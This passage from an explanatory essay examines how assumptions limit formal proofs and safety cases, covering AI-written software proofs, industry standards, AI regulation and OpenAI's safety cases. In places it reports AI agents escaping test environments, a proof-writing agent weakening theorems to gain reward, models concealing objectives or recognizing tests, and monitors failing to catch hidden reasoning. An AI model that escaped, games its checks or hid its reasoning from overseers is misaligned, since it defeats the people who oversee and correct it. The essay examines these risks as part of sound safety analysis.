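| The cart slows down at 2 m/s² or more | tests of every cart, fully loaded, on this floor; lowest result 2.3 m/s² | head mechanic | a test stop before each shift | six months, or any change of brakes, floor or maximum load | at 1.5 m/s², the cart is still moving at 0.6 m/s when it meets somebody walking towards it at 1.6 m/s |
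| Nobody approaches a moving cart at more than 1.6 m/s | three months of sensor logs; fastest approach 1.4 m/s | warehouse manager | a weekly search of the logs, with a warning at 1.5 m/s | one year, or the arrival of temporary staff before Christmas | the cart is still moving at about 0.95 m/s when it meets somebody jogging at 3 m/s |

Writing the rows can expose weak evidence. The logs in the second row come from the cart's own sensor, so they omit anyone the sensor missed. The evidence for one assumption depends on another. If the sensor is bad at detecting fast movement, the logs will look reassuring because they leave out the fast movement it missed. A ceiling camera would provide independent evidence.

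The expiry date, like the 20-year period in Leveson's TCAS example, is when someone must check the assumption again. The owner should be a person who can act if the check fails. The designers could own an assumption about the formula for stopping distance, but not an assumption that nobody runs, because they cannot enforce it.

Some assumptions look so obvious that nobody tests them. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that AI agents had reached real outside systems from test environments the developers had assumed were isolated.

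A register can be complete in every column and still lack a row, so reviewers should add to it from the defeaters they record.

### Whether the guarantee is the right one

Neither a proof checker nor a brake test can show that a guarantee is worth having. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving it correct, somebody has to decide whether "correct" means that it never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that no part of the program can block the others. The choice matters because a proof about arrival order doesn't help someone whose program freezes. Somebody also has to decide whether the proof should allow for the computer running out of memory.

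The gap can be wide even in careful work. Murray and van Oorschot cite Cohn-Gordon and Cremers, who pointed to a difference between the security people might expect from a messaging app and the properties researchers have proved about such apps.

One test is to discuss bad outcomes with the people who use the system and check whether the guarantee rules out each one. For the cart, a warehouse worker might mention a load that slides off when the cart brakes hard. Another test is to plant a bug in the program and run the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't cover that bug. Fonseca and colleagues made IronFleet execute duplicate requests, and it still passed verification.

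### Does a proof concentrate doubt?

In his 2009 explanation of the seL4 proof, Klein claimed that the proof took 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation", though he added that it was not an absolute guarantee. Herley and van Oorschot later wrote that a formal guarantee is valuable because it "concentrates [remaining] doubt on the assumptions".

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols and 16 in the parts around them, and the two seL4 defects of July 2026 were both in areas that the developers had listed as assumed. *Fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes, gives a weaker guarantee. Murray and van Oorschot point out that a program that has passed is safe from such crashes only if it never reaches a state that the fuzzer did not visit, an assumption that is almost certainly false for any large program.

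Somebody still has to examine the assumptions. Murray and van Oorschot compare them to the fine print of an insurance policy, which may turn out to exclude the disaster that has just happened. Non-expert users cannot evaluate the list, and experts may not see this as their job. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

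An auditor also can't tell from the length of a list whether the attacker was weakened to make the proof succeed, because describing an attacker who cannot measure time takes no more words than describing one who can. To check for this, the auditor can see whether the attacker in the model could have carried out recent attacks on similar systems.

The list of assumptions can also be incomplete. Succinct's SP1 Hypercube produces cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. The Ethereum Foundation explains that verification is supposed to reduce what people have to trust to a short list they can examine closely. Succinct's verification had some known limitations, but reviewers also found gaps that nobody had listed, which anyone examining only the known limitations would have missed.

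Herley and van Oorschot's claim is right if "the assumptions" means everything the proof relies on, written down or not, but too strong if it means only the written list. A proof narrows the search a great deal, but users benefit only if someone with enough time and skill finishes the search.

### Proofs that nobody can read

Until recently, the people who wrote a proof about software spent years on it and came to know its assumptions well. Language models can now write such proofs in weeks. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing proofs is one of the best uses for these models. A model may produce nonsense, but he considered it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the proof checker. When the checker rejects a proof, the model has to try again.

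Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports the largest test so far. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification company, on 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Each library came with fuzz tests, which feed inputs to a particular entry point. Anthropic's model Claude turned the expected result of these tests into a statement about every input and wrote proofs for 239 entry points.

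According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input smaller than 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try them all. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, and the work took a few weeks.

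The proofs are about compiled code, which means that nobody has to trust the compiler. They apply to a model in which each program

- runs on a RISC-V processor;
- is single-threaded, so it does only one thing at a time;
- is statically linked, so it includes all the library code it needs;
- has a fixed amount of memory and runs on a simplified version of Linux.

RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden Errors in Software") reports that the attempt to prove these properties also uncovered hundreds of bugs. In one decompression program, a counter could drop below zero, making the program write outside its memory. A bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, which ordinary fuzzing would be unlikely to reach. Others included a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used XML parser, and an error that let a download bypass its size limit.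 Claude corrected bugs and then proved the corrected programs safe, so for those libraries the guarantee covers the corrected code and not the copies people already have.

Anthropic stresses that the libraries may still have other bugs, since each guarantee covers only the stated property, inputs and assumptions. A decompressor that never crashes but returns the wrong data would satisfy the property. The 64 MB limit matters because one of the bugs needed an input almost that large. Compilers also produce different machine code for the x86 and Arm processors used in most servers and laptops, and these proofs do not cover that code.

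Other teams have begun to verify software for those processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof about a complete Linux program compiled for x86. Google DeepMind used its own AI system to verify an Arm version of the encryption library that the messaging app Signal uses.

### Keles's critique

Three weeks after Anthropic's study, the software researcher Alperen Keles responded to this wave of proofs in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026). He is optimistic about the technology and objects mainly to how people describe it. He argues that anybody can check a bug report by running the program and seeing the failure, but a proof is a claim that no failure exists, so a single mistake in the definitions, the model or the prover can invalidate it. These are also the parts that people find hardest to check.

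Verifying compiled code removes some assumptions, such as the model of each programming language. But Keles thinks the remainder is still huge, because the auditor has to trust models of the processor and of how Linux runs a program.

Keles also thinks an older safeguard has stopped working. When researchers announced that seL4 or CompCert was verified, others could assume the theorem was not trivial, because the work took so long that the researchers' reputations depended on it, reviewers examined it, and other people built on it and found bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, which is too much for anyone to review in the old way. He wants people to stop calling software verified and instead name the properties they have proved, always with a list of what they trust. He credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with publishing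 their limitations.

Results from tests of AI-written specifications support his concern. Tolmach and Klaus describe one test in which Claude had to write a formal model of Etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across servers. Claude produced roughly the model printed in the research paper on Etcd's algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across the leading AI models, such specifications scored almost 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the program. In another study, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean, and 89.5% of its statements compiled, but only 60.5% had the right meaning. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they benefit from the view that experts are still necessary, but the figures come from other people's research.

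Kleppmann's argument mostly holds for the proof itself, apart from bugs in the checker, but Keles's argument is about everything the checker takes as given. An AI agent rewarded for finishing a proof can weaken the theorem instead of finding the bug, and the checker will accept a proof of the weaker theorem.

Anthropic's study is less exposed to this than most, because the properties came from fuzz tests that people had already written for another purpose. The proofs also rely on the same kind of processor and the same model of Linux, so one careful review of the model can cover all 239 entry points. But one mistake in the model could invalidate many of the proofs.

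### What an auditor should read

Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the length of Anthropic's proofs in the title. (Keles puts it at a billion lines.) At one line per second, without a break, reading 180 million lines would take more than five and a half years. An auditor should leave that part to the proof checker and read what the checker cannot judge:

1. **The final theorem**, with all its hypotheses and every definition that it uses, followed back to the basic terms of the language.
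2. **The model of the machine and its surroundings.** The auditor should also run the model and the real system on the same inputs and compare the results. Tolmach and Klaus recommend this as a cheap way to catch errors in translation.
3. **The list of axioms**, after running the proof through a second checker.
4. **The changes to the program.** If an AI agent edited the code until a proof succeeded, somebody has to check that the program still does its job.
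5. **The failures.** Anthropic is publishing specifications for programs that it could not prove safe, and these may show where the method or the model has difficulty.

How much an auditor has to read depends on the theorem. In September 2026, Claude produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem about 13 million lines long, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*. The theorem fits on one line, and Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained its own statement of it. A program called a comparator confirmed that the two statements matched, so nobody had to trust Claude's wording. Mathematicians had been using most of the definitions for years.

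Software rarely has such a reference. In the Signal project, AI agents wrote the definitions of the processor's instructions and drafted both the specifications and the proofs. *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the agent wrote 5.3 million lines of Lean about the compiled program and flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review. This makes good use of reviewers' limited time if the agent flagged the right 1%, but an agent that misunderstood a processor instruction may not flag its definition.

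Sampling the rest at random is unlikely to catch a rare error. If one of 10,000 definitions is wrong, an auditor who reads 300 of them has only a 3% chance of finding it, and one wrong definition may be enough to invalidate the guarantee. There is no good substitute for reading every definition that the final theorem depends on, which is a reason to keep those definitions few and short.

Somebody also has to confirm that the theorem describes the program people will run. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the system exists in three forms: a paper, a protocol written in Lean, and the code that runs. The developers do not promise that all three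 agree. They provide two programs for checking the cryptographic proofs, a slow one in Lean, which the theorem covers, and a fast one in C++ for daily use. The two agreed on every test, but tests can't establish that they always will. A user who relies on the fast one therefore assumes that it agrees with the slow one, and the theorem doesn't include that assumption.

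## Reporting assumptions to customers and regulators

FlashProve's users know they depend on the fast checker only because the developers told them. The people who prove a guarantee usually know its assumptions best, but other people often have to keep those assumptions true. Several industries have long had rules for reporting such assumptions, and AI regulators have recently started to write their own.

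### From the supplier to the user

| Regime | Who writes the assumptions | Who has to accept them | If an assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway signalling (EN 50129) | the product's supplier | the company that builds the signalling system, then the railway | the safety case does not cover that installation, and the safety authority can refuse approval |
| Cars (ISO 26262) | the component's supplier | whoever builds the component into a car | engineers assess the difference, then accept it or change the car or the component |
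| Computer security (Common Criteria) | the product's vendor | the buyer | the certificate stays valid, but the product may not be secure for that buyer |

EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronics in railway signalling, requires a supplier's safety case to list *safety-related application conditions*, which are things the product's users must do for the safety argument to hold. For example, an axle counter works out whether a stretch of track is empty by counting the wheels that enter and leave it. A typical condition is that, after a reset, staff confirm the track is empty before they rely on the count.

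A company that combines such products has to show, for each condition, either that its own system fulfils it or that it has passed the condition on in its own safety case. As in contract composition, the fulfilled assumptions are discharged and the others are residual, and the railway receives the residual ones. An independent assessor checks the result, so a condition cannot easily be overlooked when one company supplies a product to another.

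A chip maker often designs a chip before it knows which car the chip will go into. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, calls such a chip a *safety element out of context*. The chip maker guesses what a typical car will require and lists its *assumptions of use* in a safety manual, for instance that a separate circuit restarts the chip if it stops responding. Whoever builds the chip into a car has to check each assumption against the car's actual design.

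Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, the vendor writes a *security target*, which lists the threats the product resists and the assumptions about its surroundings, for example that only trusted staff can reach the machine. The vendor must turn each assumption into a *security objective for the operational environment*, which tells the buyer what to provide. The evaluating laboratory takes these assumptions as true, and nobody checks whether the buyer has met them.

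Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate in 2002 under requirements that assumed well-managed users who were not hostile and connections only to systems under the same management. Jonathan Shapiro, then a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that these assumptions excluded much of what people did with Windows, including connecting it to the internet. Microsoft had disclosed everything the standard required, but a buyer who looked only at the certificate would not have known about the assumptions.

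### Assumptions in a safety-case diagram

Engineers often draw a safety case in *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Rectangles contain claims, called goals, parallelograms contain strategies for dividing a goal into smaller ones, circles contain evidence, and ovals marked "A" contain assumptions. In a diagram for the warehouse cart, the assumption "nobody approaches at more than 1.6 m/s" would be in an oval attached to the goal "the cart stops before contact".

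Assumptions can still get lost in these diagrams. GSN has another symbol for *context*, such as "Warehouse 3, normal working hours". This brings in premises about the lighting, the floor and the people without stating them or requiring evidence for them. Patrick Graydon, a safety researcher, argued in 2014 that the definitions of context were too unclear to show what such a box adds to an argument. An assumption also applies only to the part of the diagram below where it is attached. In a diagram dozens of pages long, someone who reads only the top goal sees a claim without conditions.

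The diagram may omit the most damaging assumption. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. This belief discouraged them from looking hard for hazards.

### The European code for AI models

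AI companies have begun to borrow safety cases from these industries, a development that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines. European regulators now ask for something similar. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its drafters explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they assumed the safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

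A company that signs the code has to send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model by the time it releases the model. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable and describe the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to requiring a list of the assumptions that the justification depends on and that could plausibly fail. For example, if a company argues that its filters block dangerous requests, one such condition would be someone publishing a reliable way to bypass the filters.

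The code ties these conditions to a sequence of actions:

1. If one of the listed conditions occurs, the company must update its report and repeat the full risk assessment. Near misses, new tools for the model and doubts about whether its tests still reflect real use can also trigger an update.
2. If the company then finds the risks unacceptable, it must reduce them before it proceeds, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model.
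3. If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the change.

A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but its interim report must already contain the conditions.

This is the most explicit duty to report assumptions in any of the AI rules discussed here, but the code doesn't require the conditions to be measurable, as it does for risk levels. A company could just repeat one of the code's own examples, "if the model's capabilities change materially". The code also allows "a reasonable amount of time" for the update, whereas a nuclear plant has 24 hours to repair an accumulator.

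The conditions also go to the AI Office and not necessarily to the companies that build products on the model. The full report has to explain the developer's assumptions about how others will use the model and integrate it into their systems. Those others can uphold or violate the assumptions, but the code requires the developer to publish at most a summary, with sensitive material removed. The summary has to describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment, but it doesn't have to state the conditions. By contrast, EN 50129 requires a railway supplier to tell the railway, and not only the safety authority, what the railway has to do.

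Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the fines are for breaches of the Act, leaving a condition out of a report is not automatically punishable. The code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

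### Audits in Illinois and disclosure in New York

In the United States, the most detailed rules come from the states. Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, report on each new model before deploying it, and report critical safety incidents. None of these duties specifically requires a list of assumptions.

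The Act also requires an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of what it has published. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

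The scope of the audits matters more than their start date. Crowell & Moring describe audits of "model risks and mitigations", but most of the other firms describe an audit of compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, for example, describes an audit of whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. A developer that follows its framework exactly could pass such an audit even if the framework relies on a false assumption. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor's report must also contain recommendations, which a good auditor could use to question the framework's assumptions.

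New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, however, that neither New York nor California requires independent audits. The state learns about an assumption from an incident report only after the assumption's failure has led to an incident. The EU code's conditions could give an earlier warning.

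### Evidence that cannot support the claim

A complete list of assumptions can still include one that nobody can check. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this is usually the case for the most serious AI risks. Governments want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, but most evidence comes from behavioural tests, in which a model that conceals an objective produces the same results as a model that has none.

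They rank the access that an outside examiner might have on a scale with five levels:

behavioural < outside-the-box < grey-box < white-box < state-embedded

At the lowest level of access, the examiner sees only what the model does. The "outside-the-box" level adds documentation, and higher levels give increasing access to the model's internals. For each law or guideline, let A be the level its accepted evidence implicitly requires and V the level that independent examiners can routinely get. When V is below A, the difference is the *audit gap*. Each of the seven main cases had an audit gap for at least one of its claims. Singapore's testing scheme did best because behavioural tests can support many of its claims, such as limits on bias.

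Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim *fragile* if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. In contract terms, the step from "the model passed the tests" to "the model has no hidden objective" depends on the assumption that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. A developer who writes this assumption down turns it from an implicit assumption into a residual one. Nobody can yet discharge it, but stating it is better than leaving it out because a regulator can at least see what is missing.

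To remedy this, they propose adding evidence from inside the model. They cite an experiment in which simple classifiers read a model's internal activity and caught 95–99% of its deceptive answers, while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They take most seriously the objection that such evidence could also be fragile, since a classifier may work without detecting what actually makes the model safe. A company could also train a model to pass the classifier. They therefore propose combining three kinds of internal evidence in a voluntary pilot, and say that if the pilot fails, governments should ask developers to prove less.

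Their survey is weaker than their argument. It covers 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks, but they checked only four against the original texts, and rating V takes judgement. They based V on the voluntary access that developers gave in 2024 and 2025, and some examiners now get more access.

### OpenAI's safety cases

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had escaped from test environments, the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The guidelines cover a model's training but not its later use, according to The Indian Express's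 *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* ("OpenAI Proposes Safety Guidelines for Frontier AI Training") adds that the managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The guidelines also include premortems so that staff can record their dissent.

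OpenAI followed this in November with *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an account of how it assesses and limits risk from training to release. Both documents mainly describe safeguards, so a reader has to work out the assumptions behind them. Three are fairly clear:

| Assumption | How OpenAI tests it | What a bad result triggers |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot get out of its test environment | its strongest models try to escape | if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run pauses automatically |
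| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | developers track how often it recognizes a test | a "blocking" threshold |
| Monitors can detect bad intentions in the model's written reasoning | OpenAI measures this during training and before release | a safety review before the next stage |

The second row comes closest to what a good report needs, because it connects a measurable sign to a consequence. In the first row, the pause depends on a monitor detecting the escape, so it also relies on the third assumption. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, the others still provide protection. But a model capable enough to recognize a test may also be better at escaping and at hiding its reasoning, which would defeat several layers at once.

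OpenAI had already seen an assumption about its tests fail. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that a model built for long tasks had failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. This response was sensible, but it came only after the model had failed.

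In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the guidelines a large improvement but worries about safety cases built by listing risks, presumably because the list may omit the one that matters. He also wants an attempted escape to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. The EU code already treats near misses as a reason to update a report, and a blocked attempt is useful evidence that one assumption failed and another held.

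In November, OpenAI also gave four outside organizations access to some of its internal resources. One of them, Apollo Research, has a team of six that will assess four claims over four months. Two of the claims are that no model has tried to subvert safeguards during internal use, and that any reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. The first depends partly on the second because, as with the cart's sensor logs, a clean record is weak evidence if the monitors can't detect the reasoning.

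### Confidentiality, boilerplate and liability

Companies have good reasons to keep some assumptions secret. If a company says publicly that a filter fails on certain requests, attackers learn what to try, and a description of the training data may help competitors. But a company can also cite these reasons to hide an embarrassing gap.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, described in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, offers a possible compromise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It may publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz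 objects that Apollo gets less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Still, readers at least learn where the evidence is incomplete.

Lists of assumptions can also be too long. A supplier has little reason to leave out a condition, since an unnecessary one does it almost no harm and a missing one may lead to a lawsuit. Customers then receive pages of conditions such as "staff must have suitable training" and can easily overlook the one that matters. Separating general advice from the assumptions the guarantee depends on would help, and software can do much of this where there is a formal proof.

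Assumptions can also shift responsibility. It is easier to write "the operator will stop the agent if it misbehaves" than to build an agent that stops itself. Sometimes the shift is right, because only the railway can check that its track is empty. But in its assumption about MCAS, Boeing relied on pilots to perform a task that many could not complete in time, and nobody had told them about the system. An assumption that assigns work to people should therefore come with evidence that they have agreed to do it and can do it.

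### A minimum disclosure

A useful disclosure should contain at least the following:

1. **The exact guarantee**, including the version of the system and the conditions of use. Somebody who hears only that a library "is verified" might rely on an old copy that Anthropic's no-crash proofs do not cover.
2. **Every load-bearing assumption, in a form that somebody can check.** A buyer of Windows 2000 could not measure whether users were "non-hostile", but an engineer could have compared a maximum horizontal bias with Ariane 5's trajectory.
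3. **The kind of evidence and its date.** *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) distinguishes mathematical proof, data, a decision by someone with authority, and engineering judgement supported by evidence such as tests. Only a proof counts as discharging a condition. Such a label would have exposed the weakness of the four-second rule for pilots.
4. **Who must keep the assumption true, and whether they have accepted it.** EN 50129 requires suppliers to pass conditions on explicitly, while under the Common Criteria nobody checks that the buyer has taken them over.
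5. **The sign that the assumption is failing, the required action and the deadline.** The EU code asks for the conditions and an update but sets no fixed deadline, so a model could stay on sale for weeks while its developer reassesses it.
6. **What the company has withheld and how this affects the conclusion**, as in Apollo's agreement.
7. **A dated record of changes.** MCAS became more powerful without a matching change in its safety assessment. AI systems change faster than aircraft, and *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that assurance arguments for AI agents should track changed assumptions and the events that invalidate them.

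In an invented example, an entry for an AI model might state that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, based on data from October 2026. The head of safety would be responsible for the assumption. If the model showed signs of recognizing a test in more than 2% of runs, the company would have to stop relying on those test results within a day and restrict the model until the company had better evidence. A regulator could check whether the company had followed this entry.

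The EU code already requires much of this for reports to the AI Office, including the justification, the conditions and a record of changes. The fourth item would need the largest change, because developers would have to tell the companies that build on their models which assumptions those companies are expected to keep true.

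## When a conditional proof is read as a promise of safety

A company can disclose every assumption behind a guarantee, and its customers may still remember only that somebody proved the system safe. Their reasoning probably goes like this:

1. The model satisfies the specification.
2. The company has deployed the system that the model describes.
3. Therefore, the deployed system is safe.

The conclusion needs two more premises, which people rarely mention: the assumptions hold, and the specification captures what we mean by safety. Either can be false for the warehouse cart. Its model assumes that everyone stands still, so it can hit people who walk towards it. If its load slides off onto somebody, the cart has still met its specification, because the cart itself touched nobody.

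A proof checker can confirm only the first statement. Even the second can be hard for an outsider to confirm. In the thesis of the Safeguarded AI programme, Ammann notes that people who didn't produce a proof need good reason to believe it is about the system in front of them.

### An old dispute about proving programs

Computer scientists have argued about this inference since the 1970s. In "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it and use the result in their own work, which exposes mistakes. They expected that nobody would do this for proofs about programs, because those proofs are long and dull.

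Proof checkers have since resolved part of the objection, because software can check proofs that people find too tedious to check themselves. But a checker examines only the deduction, so people still have to read the assumptions. Murray and van Oorschot credit the 1979 paper with also observing that proofs about software have many more assumptions than proofs in pure mathematics. Keles's worry that AI systems produce proofs faster than anyone can review them is a new version of the same objection.

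The philosopher James Fetzer went further in "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988). He distinguished an algorithm, which is an abstract object, from a program running on a physical machine. We can prove that an algorithm adds 2 and 2 correctly, but whether a particular computer will display 4 depends on its chips and power supply, which we can know about only from experience. Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee what a running program will do, even in principle.

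Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson, wrote an angry letter to the journal complaining that Fetzer had misrepresented the field. They said serious researchers did not claim that their proofs covered the physical machine. The logician Jon Barwise saw the problem as a familiar one in applied mathematics, where people prove things about a model and then have to judge how well it fits reality.

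Fetzer was right about the logic. Murray and van Oorschot make the same distinction when they say that a proof is deductive, whereas a claim about a real system is inductive and rests on observation. Observation therefore cannot refute a sound proof. A Rowhammer attack can compromise a verified system without disproving the theorem about its model.

But Fetzer's argument applies equally to every engineering calculation, and people still rely on bridges designed with them. Murray and van Oorschot ask when anybody last described a bridge as "proved" or "formally verified", although engineers use mathematics to design bridges much as verifiers use logic. According to Inc. Russia, Ilya Sergey, chief scientist of the verification start-up &Truth, likens proving code correct to designing a bridge, where calculations done in advance guarantee that the structure is reliable. This comparison can mislead,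 because bridge engineers also build in extra strength for whatever the calculations leave out, and a proof about software has no such margin unless somebody adds one.

If both sides agreed that a proof does not cover the machine, much of their dispute was about how other people would understand the word "verified".

### Three meanings of "secure"

"Proved secure" is even more ambiguous. Murray and van Oorschot list three things that "secure" could mean:

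| A secure system withstands | Who has this meaning in mind |
|---|---|
| the attacks that people actually carry out over some period | the owner, who wants to avoid a break-in |
| all possible attacks | many non-experts, when they hear "proved secure" |
| all attacks by an attacker with specified powers | the people who wrote the proof |

The three definitions come from the paper, as does the view that non-experts think of all possible attacks, though this is a supposition and no one was surveyed. The owner's version follows from the proof only if real attackers stay within the specified powers, which is itself an assumption.

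Murray and van Oorschot quote a 2017 workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, which says that formal methods can prove a system secure "against all possible attacks (up to modeling assumptions)". Anyone who shortens the sentence will probably drop the words in brackets, and without them the claim sounds unconditional. Researchers also alternate between conditional and unconditional language. A single paper about seL4 describes its theorem as providing "guarantees on information flow" and warns elsewhere that it is not "iron-clad".

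In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot searched Google for web pages that mentioned seL4 together with words such as "unhackable", "hack-proof" or "bug free", and got more than 8,300 results. The count is only a rough sign of confusion, because search engines estimate these totals and the results can include pages where someone denies that seL4 is bug free. Still, the exaggerated claims had spread even though the second result for "seL4 proofs" was a page where the project's developers explained why the proofs guarantee no such thing.

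The press treated HACMS, a military project, in a similar way. The programme, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, put seL4 and other verified components into drones and vehicles. In 2015, professional hackers started with access to part of an unmanned helicopter's computer system but failed to take over the helicopter in six weeks of trying. *Quanta Magazine* reported this in 2016 under the headline "Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed".

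The headline claims security against all possible attacks. The experiment showed that one skilled team's attacks had failed over six weeks, and the proofs covered certain components under stated assumptions. Both results are impressive, and they are stronger evidence together, but they don't justify the headline. The kernel crash described earlier shows that seL4 was not free of defects. Ammann's thesis describes HACMS more carefully, reporting that verified components on real systems withstood sustained attack by testers and presenting this as a sign that the approach is possible in principle.

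### The Wi-Fi handshake

A system can be insecure even when every proof about it is correct. WPA2, the standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks, begins each connection with a four-message handshake in which a phone and an access point agree on an encryption key. In 2005, researchers at Stanford proved that the key stays secret and that each side can be sure who the other is. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack that let someone nearby read traffic between the phone and the access point.

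The phone starts using the key when it receives the third message, and confirms this with the fourth. If the access point doesn't receive the confirmation, it sends the third message again. The attack exploits this:

1. The attacker blocks the fourth message, so the access point repeats the third.
2. The phone installs the same key a second time and resets its packet counter.
3. The phone encrypts new packets with key and counter values that it has already used.

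The encryption combines each packet P with a stream of bits K, which depends on the key and the counter. The operation ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. If the phone uses K for two packets, the attacker can combine the encrypted versions and K disappears:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

An attacker who can guess one packet, such as a standard request, can then work out the other.

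The attack never reveals the key, so the 2005 theorem is still true. Vanhoef and Piessens pointed this out themselves, and explained that the proof's model did not include when the phone installs the key. The encryption method had its own security proof, which assumed that nobody uses the same counter value twice with one key. Both proofs were valid, but in contract terms, the handshake did not guarantee the fresh counter that the encryption assumed.

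Better proofs were part of the remedy. In 2020, Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a model of WPA2 that included key installation and the counters, and used it to prove that the corrected protocol resists such attacks.

### Claims about provably safe AI

The stakes are higher when the claim is about advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. "Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI", a 2023 paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, argued that developers should build AGI that provably satisfies human requirements, that AI tools would soon make this feasible, and that no other path guarantees control. Its reason is that even a superintelligent machine cannot do what is mathematically impossible. Its examples include DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and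 AI chips that provably work only in permitted places.

A theorem about a chip constrains an AI system only if the real chip matches the model used in the proof. No intelligence can violate the theorem itself, but a clever adversary would look for places where the chip differs from that model.

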